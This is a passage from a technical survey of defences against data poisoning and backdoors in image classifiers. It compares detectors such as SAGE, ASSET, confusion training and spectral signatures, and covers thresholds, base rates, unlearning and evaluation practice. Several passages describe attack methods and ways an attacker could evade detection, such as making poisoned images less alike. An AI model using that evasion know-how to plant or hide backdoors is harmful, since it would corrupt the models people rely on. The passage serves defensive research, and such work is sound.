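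The simplest classifier to train on the activations of both clean and poisoned samples is a linear probe, which gives each activation a weight and adds up the results. With 22 verified samples and 512 activations each, some choice of weights will almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels "clean" and "poisoned" were assigned at random. Many sets of weights fit equally well, and most of them rely on coincidences, such as both poisoned pictures having a dark background.

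*Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) cites results from learning theory suggesting that a defender may be unable to learn to detect the remaining poison when few poisoned samples are known, the data has many dimensions and the manipulation is hard to see. In one of the paper's examples, the defender knows of 500 poisoned images, each made up of 3,072 numbers.

Deleting only the known poison isn't enough either. Goel and colleagues manipulated 1% of the training data and then retrained without 80% of the manipulated samples, and the harmful effects remained.

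### How SAGE uses verified samples

SAGE, Han and colleagues' detector, avoids overfitting by not adjusting any weights to the verified samples. It uses the extractor they trained on CIFAR-100 to place similar images close together, and then lets the verified samples vote on each remaining training image. Let $g_j$ be 1 if verified sample *j* is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and let $\text{sim}(i,j)$ be the cosine similarity between the feature vectors of image *i* and sample *j*. The poison score of image *i* is

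$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau \, \text{sim}(i,j)} \, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau \, \text{sim}(i,j)}}$$

This is a weighted average of the verdicts, with more weight given to more similar samples. The scale $\tau$ sets how strongly the weights depend on similarity. SAGE removes every image with a score of at least 0.5.

Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.8 to each of two verified poisoned samples and 0.5 to each of 20 clean ones. At a scale of 10, its score is

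$$\frac{2e^{8}}{2e^{8} + 20e^{5}} \approx 0.67$$

so SAGE removes it. At a scale of 5, the score is only 0.31 because the clean samples outvote the poisoned ones. With ten times as many clean samples as poisoned ones, an image like this has to be closer to the poison by at least $\ln(10)/\tau$. That is 0.23 at a scale of 10 and 0.46 at a scale of 5.

The extractor learns the scale during training, and SAGE then keeps it fixed. Han and colleagues report a scale of about 13 in one comparison and 3.5 in another, apparently for the same settings. The required gap would be 0.18 with the first value and 0.65 with the second, so the two versions could remove quite different images.

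The references used in training have to cover every class. Han and colleagues used 200 at a time, two from each of the 100 classes. When they tried 22, most images had no reference from their own class, and the learned scale fell to zero, which gives every reference equal weight.

### Results on triggerless attacks

For CIFAR-10, the verified set contained 22 images, with two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones overall. Han and colleagues tested three clean-label attacks that work without a trigger. Each attack used 500 poisoned images and was tested at three limits on how much the attacker could change a pixel. Feature collision is the fish-and-dog attack. Bullseye polytope, as Goldblum and colleagues explain, surrounds the attacked test image with poisoned images in activation space so that it stays at their average. Gradient matching alters images so that training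 on them changes the weights in the direction that would make the network misclassify the test image.

The ranges below cover the three limits, with counts averaged over 20 runs.

| Attack | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, SAGE | Poison found by SAGE | Clean images removed by SAGE | Poison found by Deep k-NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 15–35% | 0% | 490–497 | 272–506 | 34–115 |
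| Bullseye polytope | 95–100% | 0% | 496–500 | 336–358 | 65–219 |
| Gradient matching | 75–100% | 0–5% | 480–496 | 331–417 | 19–56 |

SAGE removed between 769 and 995 images in total, less than 2% of the dataset. Two verified poisoned images were therefore enough to find nearly all the others.

Deep k-NN did far worse in Han and colleagues' tests than in its original tests. One reason may be that Peri and colleagues tested only poisoned sets that had fooled an undefended network, while feature collision mostly failed in Han and colleagues' tests. If an altered dog image's activations stay close to those of other dogs instead of moving close to those of fish, its neighbours are still dogs and the vote can't detect it. This doesn't explain Deep k-NN's poor result against bullseye polytope, an attack that nearly always succeeded.

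The attack success rates are weaker evidence than the counts of poisoned images found. With the tightest limit on gradient matching, Deep k-NN found only 19 of the 500 poisoned images, yet attack success fell from 75% to 10%. Accuracy also fell, from 94.9% to 89.7%, although Deep k-NN had removed only 205 images. Accuracy fell by a similar amount with SAGE. Removing so little data can hardly explain that drop, so the defended and undefended networks may have differed in some other way that also weakened the attack.

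On Tiny ImageNet, SAGE found 126 of 250 poisoned images in a bullseye polytope attack but also removed 61 clean ones. Attack success fell from six of 20 trials to two.

SAGE did much worse when Han and colleagues drew the verified clean samples at random instead of taking the same number from each class. It needed about five verified poisoned images to do as well as it had with two, and it removed roughly 1,500 to 2,200 clean images, compared with 180 to 220 for a balanced set. The removal counts for the same attacks imply a higher figure for the balanced set, between 347 and 506, but this is still far below 1,500.

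The voting formula suggests an explanation, assuming the extractor produces similar features for ordinary and altered dogs. With two clean dogs and two altered ones in the verified set, an ordinary dog is about equally similar to all four, and the clean samples from other classes push its score just below 0.5. With only one clean dog and two altered ones, the score can rise to nearly 0.67, and SAGE starts removing ordinary dogs. A random draw of 20 images from ten equal classes includes fewer than two dogs 39% of the time.

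### Results on clean-label backdoors

Han and colleagues also compared SAGE with four other detectors on backdoors that poison 10% of one CIFAR-10 class without changing any labels. Narcissus computes a trigger that pushes images strongly towards the target class. The three Wicked attacks use simpler triggers but choose which images to poison, because some contribute more to the attack than others. Each cell shows attack success followed by clean accuracy after retraining.

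| Defence | Narcissus | Wicked-BadNets | Wicked-Blended | Wicked-SIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% / 95% | 90% / 95% | 94% / 95% | 94% / 95% |
| SAGE | 13% / 93% | 27% / 95% | 46% / 95% | 34% / 94% |
| Activation clustering | 4% / 90% | 89% / 95% | 94% / 94% | 94% / 94% |
| SPECTRE | 12% / 90% | 90% / 94% | 56% / 94% | 76% / 94% |
| Confusion training | 10% / 91% | 81% / 95% | 57% / 94% | 76% / 95% |
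| FLARE | 5% / 54% | 7% / 55% | 10% / 46% | 7% / 49% |

FLARE, which clusters activations from many layers, suppressed the Wicked attacks best, but the resulting network was wrong about half the time. SAGE was the only method that substantially weakened all four attacks and kept accuracy above 90%. Even with SAGE, the attacks still succeeded on 27% to 46% of triggered images, so an attacker would still have a working backdoor.

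SAGE also had an advantage, since its verified set included two images from the attack it was meant to detect. Even so, activation clustering, SPECTRE and confusion training all left Narcissus with a lower success rate than SAGE did.

The results for Narcissus depend heavily on the amount of poison. In ASSET's tests, the attacker poisoned 25 images instead of 500, and the attack still succeeded almost every time on an undefended network. Activation clustering, SPECTRE and confusion training found none of the poisoned images, Beatrix found 12%, and ASSET found 92%.

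### Where verified poison comes from

Researchers can easily pick two poisoned images because they planted the poison themselves. Goel and colleagues suggest that a real defender could act on a tip-off or carefully inspect a random part of the dataset, which should give a representative sample of the poison.

Collecting SAGE's 22 verified samples by random inspection would require checking far more than 22 images. If 1% of the dataset is poisoned, a perfect inspector would have to check about 200 images to find two poisoned ones. An inspector who catches 14% of clean-label poison, as the inspectors in Zeng and colleagues' study did, would have to check about 1,400. At that study's false alarm rate, the same inspector would also flag well over 100 clean images, so nearly all the flagged images would be clean. A forensic expert might do better by spending longer on each image.

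A defender can also work backwards from an attack that has already happened. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) starts from an input that the network got wrong. It groups training samples by their effect on the network's weights and discards groups it finds weren't responsible for the error, until only suspected poison remains. Across six kinds of attack on images and malware data, the method found 96.8% of the poisoned samples, and more than 98.4% of the samples it identified were poisoned.

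Influence functions are a more direct approach that estimates how much each training sample contributed to a given prediction. Shan and colleagues got less than 69% precision with them on a BadNets attack, and *Delta-Influence* (2024) also reports that standard influence functions fail to identify poisoned samples accurately in deep networks.

Tracing can start only after someone notices an attack on a deployed network, and the attack may have done harm by then. When tracing works as well as Shan and colleagues report, it leaves few of that attack's poisoned samples for a detector like SAGE to find.

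### Poison unlike the verified samples

SAGE relies on the unknown poison resembling the known poison. In Han and colleagues' tests it did, because both came from the same attack and the same class. If a second attacker's images are no closer to the verified poison than to the clean samples, the two poisoned votes count for only 2 in 22, or a score of 0.09, and SAGE keeps the images whatever the scale.

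A detector that relies only on clean references doesn't have this limitation. In a test on CIFAR-10 with four simultaneous backdoors, each aimed at a different class, ASSET detected at least 86.8% of the poisoned samples from each backdoor.

A mistake in the verified set can also cause SAGE to miss an attack. In the earlier example, suppose one of the 20 samples verified as clean is actually poisoned and has a similarity of 0.8 to the image in question. The score at a scale of 10 drops from 0.67 to 0.51. With two such mistakes, it drops to 0.41, and no scale can raise it to 0.5, because the wrongly verified samples count as much as the poisoned ones. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test this kind of contamination.

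Han and colleagues also didn't test attackers who try to evade the method. An attacker without access to the extractor can't calculate the similarities directly and doesn't know which images the defender will verify, but could still make the poisoned images less alike, so that finding a few of them reveals little about the others. Han and colleagues expect this to make each poisoned image less effective, but they haven't measured by how much.

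## Deciding what to flag and what to do with it

Most detectors give each sample a score. The defender then has to choose a cut-off and decide what to do with the samples beyond it. Both choices depend on how rare poisoned samples are.

### Why most flagged samples can be clean

Suppose 500 of 50,000 samples are poisoned, and a detector has a true positive rate (TPR) of 95% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 5%. It flags 475 poisoned samples and 2,475 clean ones, so only 16% of the flagged samples are poisoned. If a share *p* of the dataset is poisoned, the precision is

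$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \cdot \text{TPR}}{p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

The same detector gives very different results at other poisoning rates:

| Poisoned samples in 50,000 | Poisoned samples flagged | Clean samples flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 2,375 | 2,375 | 50% |
| 500 | 475 | 2,475 | 16% |
| 50 | about 48 | about 2,498 | 2% |

With 500 poisoned samples, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for the precision to reach 90%.

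Precision is much higher if the detector finds the target class first. If the 500 poisoned samples share a label with 5,000 clean ones and the detector checks only that class, it flags 250 clean samples and its precision is 66%. The drawback is that the clean samples lost all come from that class. For BAAT, a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues report a false positive rate of 2.44%, or about 1,200 clean images. In their case study of this attack, only the target class looked suspicious. If that was true in every run, their detector discarded about 27% of the clean images in that class.

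### Removing a fixed number of samples

Tran and colleagues remove 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned samples, and SPECTRE uses the same rule. The extra half is a margin for error, since some clean samples may rank above poisoned ones. A defender who expects 250 poisoned samples in a class removes 375, so at least 125 of them are clean even if the estimate is right. The table shows the results for other amounts of poison, assuming every poisoned sample ranks above every clean one.

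| Poisoned samples in the class | Poison removed | Clean samples removed | Poison left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 375 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 275 | 0 |
| 250 | 250 | 125 | 0 |
| 500 | 375 | 0 | 125 |

Underestimating the number of poisoned images is more dangerous than overestimating it, because 125 can be enough for a working backdoor, as in Hayase and colleagues' one-pixel attack. An overestimate wastes clean data, especially because Tran and colleagues apply the removal rule to every class. A guess of 250 per class would discard 3,750 images from an unpoisoned copy of CIFAR-10.

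Changing the cut-off doesn't help if the score ranks the samples wrongly. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on a class with 100 poisoned images and flagged the 135 images with the highest scores. For most pairs of classes, this caught no poisoned images. Choosing 135 at random would have caught about 15, so the score must have ranked the poisoned images as less suspicious than typical clean ones.

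### Choosing a threshold

A defender without trusted samples must set the threshold using earlier experiments or the suspect data itself, for example by comparing classes or using the silhouette test. Such thresholds may not suit a dataset with a different structure. *RPP* tested this on handwritten digits by making nine classes much smaller than the tenth and labelling triggered images from the small classes as the large one. Each cell shows the share of poison found, followed by the false positive rate.

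| Size of the large class relative to the others | Activation clustering | ASSET |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 61.8% / 10.4% | 88.1% / 38.0% |
| 10 times | 57.2% / 8.9% | 97.5% / 53.1% |
| 100 times | 31.5% / 0.8% | 33.3% / 52.7% |
| 200 times | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0% / 0% |

Defenders who have trusted clean samples can set the threshold in a more principled way. *RPP*'s own detector adds random noise to an image and measures how much the network's class probabilities change. Poisoned images tend to change less, because attackers design triggers to work reliably. The defender computes this score for a set of trusted images and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of them fall below it, which is a form of conformal prediction. If a new clean image comes from the same distribution as 199 trusted ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 possible positions in the ranking. With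 the threshold at the tenth-lowest trusted score, the chance of a false alarm is therefore 10 in 200, or 5%, whatever the shape of the distribution.

The size of the trusted set limits how strict this threshold can be. With 30 trusted samples, the lowest false positive rate it can promise is 1 in 31, or about 3%. Yang and colleagues want 1% from 30 samples per class, so they assume that clean scores follow a bell curve. Their threshold is

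$$\tau = \bar{s} + t\,\hat{\sigma}\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{m}}$$

where $\bar{s}$ and $\hat{\sigma}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $m$ trusted scores, and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution. For 30 samples, the threshold is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean.

The actual false positive rate can be far above 1%, as the estimate of 27% for BAAT's target class suggests. Yang and colleagues got many false alarms from checking every class, which they attribute to the detector fitting its scoring direction to the suspect samples. Even clean suspect samples can therefore score higher than the trusted ones. A threshold from trusted data is reliable only if the defender treats both groups the same way. *RPP* may have a milder version of this problem, because its network trains on the suspect samples and apparently not on the trusted ones.

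The threshold should also depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does. *Proactive Disentangled Modeling of Trigger-Object Pairings for Backdoor Defense* (2025) argues that missing a poisoned image can do far more harm than wrongly flagging a few clean ones. This is a good argument for a loose threshold if the defender only deletes flagged samples. The argument is weaker if the defender relabels them, because each false alarm then adds a wrong label to the data.

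### Running the detector on clean data

A defender usually doesn't know whether a dataset is poisoned, so it matters how much a detector flags in clean data. Hou and colleagues ran six detectors on unpoisoned data. Three of them test whether a prediction stays the same when the input or the network is changed. SCALE-UP amplifies all the pixels, MSPC amplifies selected pixels, and IBD-PSC scales the network's weights.

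| Detector | Clean images flagged, CIFAR-10 | Clean images flagged, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 7.31% | 0.49% |
| SCALE-UP | 31.44% | 4.62% |
| MSPC | 0.45% | 0.61% |
| IBD-PSC | 1.31% | 0.05% |
| Confusion training | 7.90% | 18.65% |
| FLARE | 0.01% | 2.89% |

A detector that does well on one dataset can do poorly on another. FLARE flagged about five images in CIFAR-10 but about 2,900 in Tiny ImageNet. Yang and colleagues' detector flagged none in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet.

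Researchers can also measure how much a defence lowers accuracy when there is no attack. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) reports that a defence called HARVEY lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points across five combinations of dataset and network.

### Combining two detectors on medical images

In September 2026, Tamang combined spectral signatures with activation clustering and tested the result on chest X-rays and CIFAR-10. The score of sample *i* is

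$$g_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\hat{s}_i + \tfrac{1}{2}f_i$$

Here $\hat{s}_i$ is the sample's spectral score as a percentile rank within its class, from 0 to 1. The flag $f_i$ is 1 if the sample is in the smaller of its class's two clusters and that cluster makes up at most 35% of the class, and 0 otherwise. The 35% limit is meant to prevent false alarms in clean classes.

The flag makes up half the score, so a flagged sample always ranks at least as high as an unflagged one. The spectral rank only orders the samples within each group.

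| Dataset | Share of dataset poisoned | AUROC, spectral signatures | Poison found by clustering | AUROC, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.545 | 0% | 0.545 |

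The combination beat spectral signatures in every test but the last. Tamang leaves open whether it beat clustering, because the table uses a different metric for clustering. But a yes-or-no flag also has an AUROC, equal to (1 + TPR − FPR)/2. With 10% of the X-rays poisoned, clustering raised no false alarms, so its AUROC was about 0.998, slightly better than that of the combined score.

The percentile ranks that lowered the spectral AUROC also limit what any cut-off can catch, because it has to flag the same share of every class. In one run with 235 poisoned X-rays, Tamang flagged the 235 images with the highest spectral ranks, or 5% of the dataset, and caught 73 of the poisoned images (31%). Since 5% of the target class is only about 72 images, even a perfect ranking within the class could hardly have caught more.

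Tamang also tried a stricter rule that flags a sample only if clustering flags it and its spectral rank is in the top 10% of its class. In the same run, the rule caught 145 of the 235 poisoned images, the most it could catch because 145 is a tenth of the target class. Clustering alone caught all 235 with no false alarms.

When 10% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned, the attack succeeded 97.2% of the time, but both detectors failed, so the combined score failed too. The stricter rule also didn't prevent false alarms, since in the two runs where clustering flagged images in unpoisoned CIFAR-10, the stricter rule flagged some of the same images.

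### Reviewing flagged samples

A person can check the flagged samples before the defender acts on them. In the base-rate example, that means checking 2,950 samples instead of 50,000. Chen and colleagues save more time by summarising each cluster, for example by averaging its images into one. The average of the poisoned cluster in class "0" looks like a 9, so the reviewer also learns the correct label.

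Reviewers can also mistakenly return poisoned samples to the training set. If they made errors at the same rates as the professional inspectors in Zeng and colleagues' study, they would return about 38 of the 475 flagged poisoned samples when the labels were false, and more than 400 in a clean-label attack.

### Deleting and retraining

The usual response is to delete the flagged samples and train a new network on the rest. Yang and colleagues compared this with two controls. One deletes exactly the poisoned samples. The other deletes as many samples from each class as their detector did, but at random. These are the averages for CIFAR-10:

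| Samples deleted | Attack success | Accuracy | Accuracy on the target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 93.6% | 94.6% | 92.6% |
| Flagged by the detector | 0.5% | 94.6% | 93.0% |
| Exactly the poisoned ones | 1.1% | 94.9% | 95.3% |

The random control shows that the attack failed because the detector chose the right samples, not because the dataset shrank. The detector's false alarms lowered accuracy by 0.3 percentage points overall compared with perfect deletion, but by 2.3 points on the target class. The gap on the target class was 3.6 points for CIFAR-100 and 2.4 for Tiny ImageNet. Perfect deletion is a demanding standard, though, since a network trained on the original, unpoisoned CIFAR-10 scored only 92.8% on the target class.

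Retraining fails if too much poison remains. In the test by Goel and colleagues, a fifth of the poison (100 images for CIFAR-10) was enough to preserve its effects. Schoepf (2024) explains in *Potion* that the undiscovered samples plant the backdoor again in the new network. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) adds that full retraining is therefore not the gold standard for removing poison, although it is when someone asks a company to delete their personal data.

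How much poisoned data it takes to compromise a model depends on the attack. FLARE missed about 970 images poisoned with the untargeted form of WaNet, yet retraining reduced attack success from 75.6% to 1.8%.

Deleting poisoned samples also doesn't restore the clean examples the attacker altered. In one of Hou and colleagues' tests, a clean-label attack poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, apparently the whole target class. FLARE found every poisoned image and flagged no clean ones, but the retrained network was only 84.6% accurate, compared with 94.2% for a network trained on clean data. A drop of about this size would be expected if the network had no examples left of one of the ten classes.

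### Relabelling

Chen and colleagues repaired a network by correcting the poisoned samples' labels and continuing to train it on those samples alone. They tested this on handwritten digits with 33% of the data poisoned. Training converged after 14 epochs (passes through the samples), while retraining from scratch on the full dataset took 80. Each repair epoch also covered only about a third of the data, so the repair processed roughly 17 times fewer images. On a mixture of clean and poisoned test images, it reduced the error for each digit from 31–35% to at most 1.6%.

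Relabelling poisoned samples has an advantage over deleting them, because the network then sees triggered images with correct labels and can learn to ignore the trigger. But the defender has to know each sample's source class. Chen and colleagues can get the source class from their reclassification test, which works best when all the poison in a cluster comes from one class. Relabelling doesn't help against a clean-label attack, because the poisoned samples already have correct labels.

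False alarms also do more harm with relabeling than with deletion. In the base-rate example, relabeling all 2,950 flagged samples would correct at most 475 labels and make 2,475 wrong.

### Unlearning

Unlearning changes the existing network instead of training a new one. In every epoch, Hou and colleagues first adjust the weights to increase the network's error on the flagged samples, measured against the attacker's labels. They then train the network normally on the remaining samples to restore its accuracy.

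The table compares this with deletion and retraining for three attacks on CIFAR-10. Each cell shows attack success, then clean accuracy. SIBA uses an almost invisible trigger that changes few pixels.

| Attack | Unpoisoned network | Backdoored network | Delete and retrain | Unlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, all-to-all | 0.5% / 94.2% | 83.4% / 92.7% | 0.8% / 93.5% | 0.2% / 93.1% |
| IAD, all-to-one | 5.3% / 94.2% | 100% / 93.8% | 5.9% / 94.1% | 1.4% / 92.3% |
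| SIBA, all-to-one | 25.1% / 94.2% | 98.7% / 94.3% | 23.9% / 94.2% | 2.7% / 92.2% |

SIBA's trigger makes even an unpoisoned network give the attacker's label a quarter of the time, so retraining can't be expected to reduce attack success below that rate. Unlearning can, because it directly trains the network not to give that label when the trigger is present. Across 15 all-to-one and all-to-all attacks, attack success after unlearning never exceeded 6.6%. Clean accuracy averaged 91.7%, compared with 92.9% after deletion and retraining.

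Because FLARE raised almost no false alarms, these tests don't show what happens when most flagged samples are clean. Increasing the error on a clean sample trains the network away from the right answer.

Another method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, shrinks the weights that matter much more for the known poison than for the rest of the data. Goel and colleagues found that it could remove a BadNets backdoor when only 10% of the poison had been identified. But it substantially reduced overall accuracy and failed completely when the attacker had swapped labels between two classes.

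### What a credible evaluation reports

Attack success after a defence can be a poor measure of detection. In one test by Han and colleagues, SAGE and a defence called EPIC both reduced a triggerless attack's success to 5%, but SAGE removed about 900 images and EPIC about 20,200. EPIC caught about 60 of the 500 poisoned images, whereas removing 20,200 images at random would have caught about 200. Something other than detecting poisoned images must therefore have reduced the attack's success under EPIC.

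A credible evaluation therefore reports:

- the poisoning rate, both for the whole dataset and for the target class;
- how many poisoned samples the detector missed;
- how many clean samples it discarded, in total and in the class that lost the most;
- what it flags on an unpoisoned copy of the dataset, over several training runs;
- any help the defender received, such as verified samples, the target class or the number of poisoned samples;
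- how the researchers set the threshold, and whether they needed to know which samples were poisoned to do it;
- clean accuracy after the repair, overall and for the target class;
- attack success after the repair, next to the same trigger's success on a network trained on clean data;
- the results of deleting the same number of samples at random and of deleting exactly the poisoned ones;
- separate results for each attack, including clean-label, all-to-all and untargeted attacks and attackers who know how the detector works.

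## When poisoned and clean activations do not separate

Activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and FLARE need no verified samples, so they have to rely on assumptions about what poison looks like. Wu and colleagues group the first three together because they look for unusual activations in a single backdoored network. In one form or another, such detectors assume that:

- poisoned samples are a minority, usually of their class;
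- they resemble one another inside the network;
- they differ there from clean samples with the same label by more than those clean samples differ among themselves.

### How the assumptions fail

| Condition | What goes wrong | What the defender sees |
|---|---|---|
| Most of a class is poisoned | The clean samples are the minority | Two clear clusters, and the detector flags the clean one |
| Very few poisoned samples | They don't form a visible group or add much variance | One cloud, with unusual clean samples scoring highest |
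| Several triggers | The poison splits into smaller groups | Several small clusters or none, and no direction that stands out |
| Several target classes | Each class contains less of the poison | No class that stands out from the others |
| Correct labels | Only the trigger and any distortion set the poison apart | One cloud and a low silhouette score |
| Natural subgroups | Clean samples differ from one another as much as poison does | Two clear clusters, both clean |

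Published plots show the poisoned points in a different colour, but a defender does not know which points are poisoned, so the same plot can have more than one explanation. A single cluster may be a clean class or a class in which poisoned and clean samples overlap. Two clusters may be clean and poisoned images, or they may both be clean, such as cats and dogs in a class called "pets".

In *ASSET*, Pan, Zeng and colleagues blended a trigger into varying numbers of CIFAR-10 images. When they poisoned 25 images, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and activation clustering each missed all 25. When they poisoned 10,000, the three methods missed only 226, 27 and 306, respectively. The researchers conclude that most detectors work better when there is less poison, but at the lower of these two rates, these three missed fewer poisoned images but a larger share of them.

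*RPP* leaves out backdoors with several triggers or targets because they are still hard to detect. Dilution explains part of the difficulty. In CIFAR-10, 500 relabelled images make up about 9% of a single target class, but only 1% of each class if the attacker spreads them across all ten. Abbasi and colleagues conclude that activation filters work against many attacks that use a patch and false labels, while many older defences struggle when each image has its own trigger.

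Natural subgroups cause a different mistake. Pan and colleagues show that when poison is rare, fitting two bell curves to the detection scores tends to split the clean samples between the curves instead of separating out the poison.

Some attackers also reduce the separation deliberately.

### Is a trigger different from any other feature?

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue that no detector can recognise triggers in general without assumptions about the data or the attack, because a trigger can be any pattern, including one that already occurs in the data. Methods for finding outliers get their guarantees from knowing something about the clean data, such as that it follows a bell curve, but nobody has such a description for photographs.

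In one example, they pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the trained network more likely to predict "cat". Some triggers work even when the training data has not been tampered with. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet network predict "tennis ball", and earlier work found that antlers have a similar effect for the class "deer" in CIFAR-10.

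The tennis ball is weak evidence about detecting poison, because nobody poisoned those images. A detector that removed every picture of a tennis ball would destroy a useful class. The hats are a better example, since an attacker did add them and the resulting images look fairly natural. But those images keep their correct labels. If an attacker labels stop signs as speed limits, an inspector who assumes that labels should match the pictures can notice the error without knowing the trigger. The argument is therefore strongest for clean-label attacks.

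Pan and colleagues offer a counterargument from statistics. Let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be the distributions of clean and poisoned samples. The total variation distance between them is 0 if they are identical and 1 if no sample could come from both. If a sample is equally likely to be clean or poisoned, the lowest error rate that any detector can reach is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \lVert P_1 - P_2 \rVert_{TV}\right)$$

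If poisoned samples never occur naturally, the distance is 1, so a perfect detector exists, but the defender still needs a way to find it. The condition can fail in the hat example, because people photograph cats in hats.

The two positions are compatible because Khaddaj and colleagues consider a defender who knows nothing about the structure of clean data, while Pan and colleagues give the defender a set of clean samples. Clean samples also make the question easier to define, because the defender can look for a link between a pattern and a label that appears in the suspect data but not in the clean set. Tennis balls would appear in both, so the defender would have no reason to flag them. The hats would stand out only if the clean set contained enough cats to show how rarely cats wear hats.

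### Searching for the strongest feature

Having argued that some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues choose the one that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. For a feature $\phi$, let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average output for images with that feature when exactly $k$ other training images have it. The output here is the margin by which the network favours the image's label. The strength of the feature is the effect of adding one more such image:

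$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

Suppose the average margin for triggered images is −1.0 when the training set contains ten other triggered images and −0.7 when it contains eleven. The trigger's strength at $k = 10$ is then 0.3.

The defender doesn't know which feature to measure, so the method first estimates how every training image affects every other one. The researchers trained 100,000 networks for each test, usually on a random half of CIFAR-10. For each image $z$, they then fitted weights $w_{z,i}$ so that adding up the weights of the images in a training subset approximates the output for $z$. For a group $G$ of images that share a feature, in a dataset of $n$ images, the strength is approximately

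$$\frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{z \in G} \left( \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{i \in G} w_{z,i} - \frac{1}{n - |G|} \sum_{i \notin G} w_{z,i} \right)$$

A group's strength is large when its members raise one another's outputs much more than other images do. Finding the strongest group exactly would take too long, so the algorithm starts with a random group and swaps images in and out as long as this increases the strength. It does this 1,000 times for each of several group sizes. The images that appear most often in the final groups get the highest scores, and the defender usually removes the top 10%.

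In eight tests on CIFAR-10, networks retrained after this step classified 83% to 85% of triggered images correctly, compared with 11% to 76% without a defence. Activation clustering and SPECTRE never improved the figure by more than ten percentage points. However, a defence called inverse self-paced learning did better than the new method in six of the eight tests and had higher clean accuracy in all eight. It assumes that poisoned samples don't help a network classify clean ones. Its worst result was 71%, on a clean-label attack.

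The method also discards many clean images. In the tests with 1.5% of the dataset poisoned, at least 4,250 of the 5,000 images it removed were clean. Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points across all eight tests.

The assumption failed at first in a test with 5% poison. A random half of the dataset contained about 1,250 poisoned images, enough that adding more didn't change the output, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training on random 30% subsets solved the problem. The researchers found the cause by plotting the outputs for the poisoned images, which a defender couldn't do. All eight tests used standard attacks, so they don't show whether the method would find the hats.

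### Confusion training

A defender can also try to create the separation, as Qi and colleagues propose. The defender controls the training, and the network used for detection doesn't have to be accurate, so it can fit the poison and little else. Confusion training produces such a network in four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on the suspect data.
2. Continue training on batches of suspect samples mixed with clean samples that have deliberately wrong labels.
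3. Drop the suspect samples with the highest error and repeat, so that poison makes up a growing share of the rest.
4. Look for classes that seem to contain two groups, and flag the samples in them whose labels the network still predicts.

In the second step, the network minimises

$$\frac{\ell_{\text{suspect}} + (\lambda - 1)\,\ell_{\text{mislabelled}}}{\lambda}$$

where each $\ell$ is the average error on one kind of batch, and $\lambda$ is greater than 2, so that the mislabelled samples count for more. If clean stop signs keep appearing with labels other than "stop", the network can't use a sign's colour or shape to predict its label. The clean set contains no stickers, so the link between the sticker and "speed limit" survives. The defender draws new wrong labels at every step because the network could memorise fixed ones.

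The standard version uses 2,000 clean samples. They don't need to be labeled, because the ordinary network's predictions are accurate enough to use for choosing wrong labels. In 20 tests on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, including six with attacks designed to reduce separation, the method found at least 94% of the poisoned samples and flagged at most 3.5% of the clean ones. In a separate test with an all-to-all attack, it found 86.6% of the poisoned samples.

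With only 250 clean samples, the method found at least 84% of the poisoned images on CIFAR-10, but it also flagged up to 21% of the clean ones. It gave stable results on ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 but often failed on VGG-16 and DenseNet-121. The researchers attribute the failures to these two networks being harder to train.

The method also works on larger datasets, although the false alarm rate varies. On ImageNet, with 1.3 million images and 1% of them poisoned, it found at least 99.5% of the poison and flagged about 0.1% of the clean images, so roughly nine in ten flagged images were poisoned. On a set of 600,000 malware and ordinary program files, also with 1% poison, it found nearly all of the poison but flagged 3% of the clean files, so about a quarter of the flagged files were poisoned.

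### ASSET

Confusion training needs labels on the suspect data. Pan and colleagues designed ASSET to work without them. It trains a network towards opposite goals on clean reference samples and on suspect samples. Without labels, both goals concern how much the network's $k$ output scores vary:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{var}} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \left( f_i(x) - \bar{f}(x) \right)^2$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the $i$-th score for sample $x$ and $\bar{f}(x)$ is the average score. Scores of (2, 2, 2) have a variance of 0, and scores of (6, 0, 0) have a variance of 8. Training alternates between lowering the variance on the reference samples and raising it on the suspect ones. Clean suspect samples resemble the reference samples, so the two effects roughly cancel for them. Nothing offsets the increase for poisoned samples, so they end up with a high variance. If the suspect data has labels, ASSET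 raises the ordinary classification error instead.

This simple version fails when poison is rare, because most batches contain almost none of it. It also fails when the network learns the backdoor slowly. Training then has to continue so long that the network memorises which samples belong to which set, and even clean suspect samples get a high variance.

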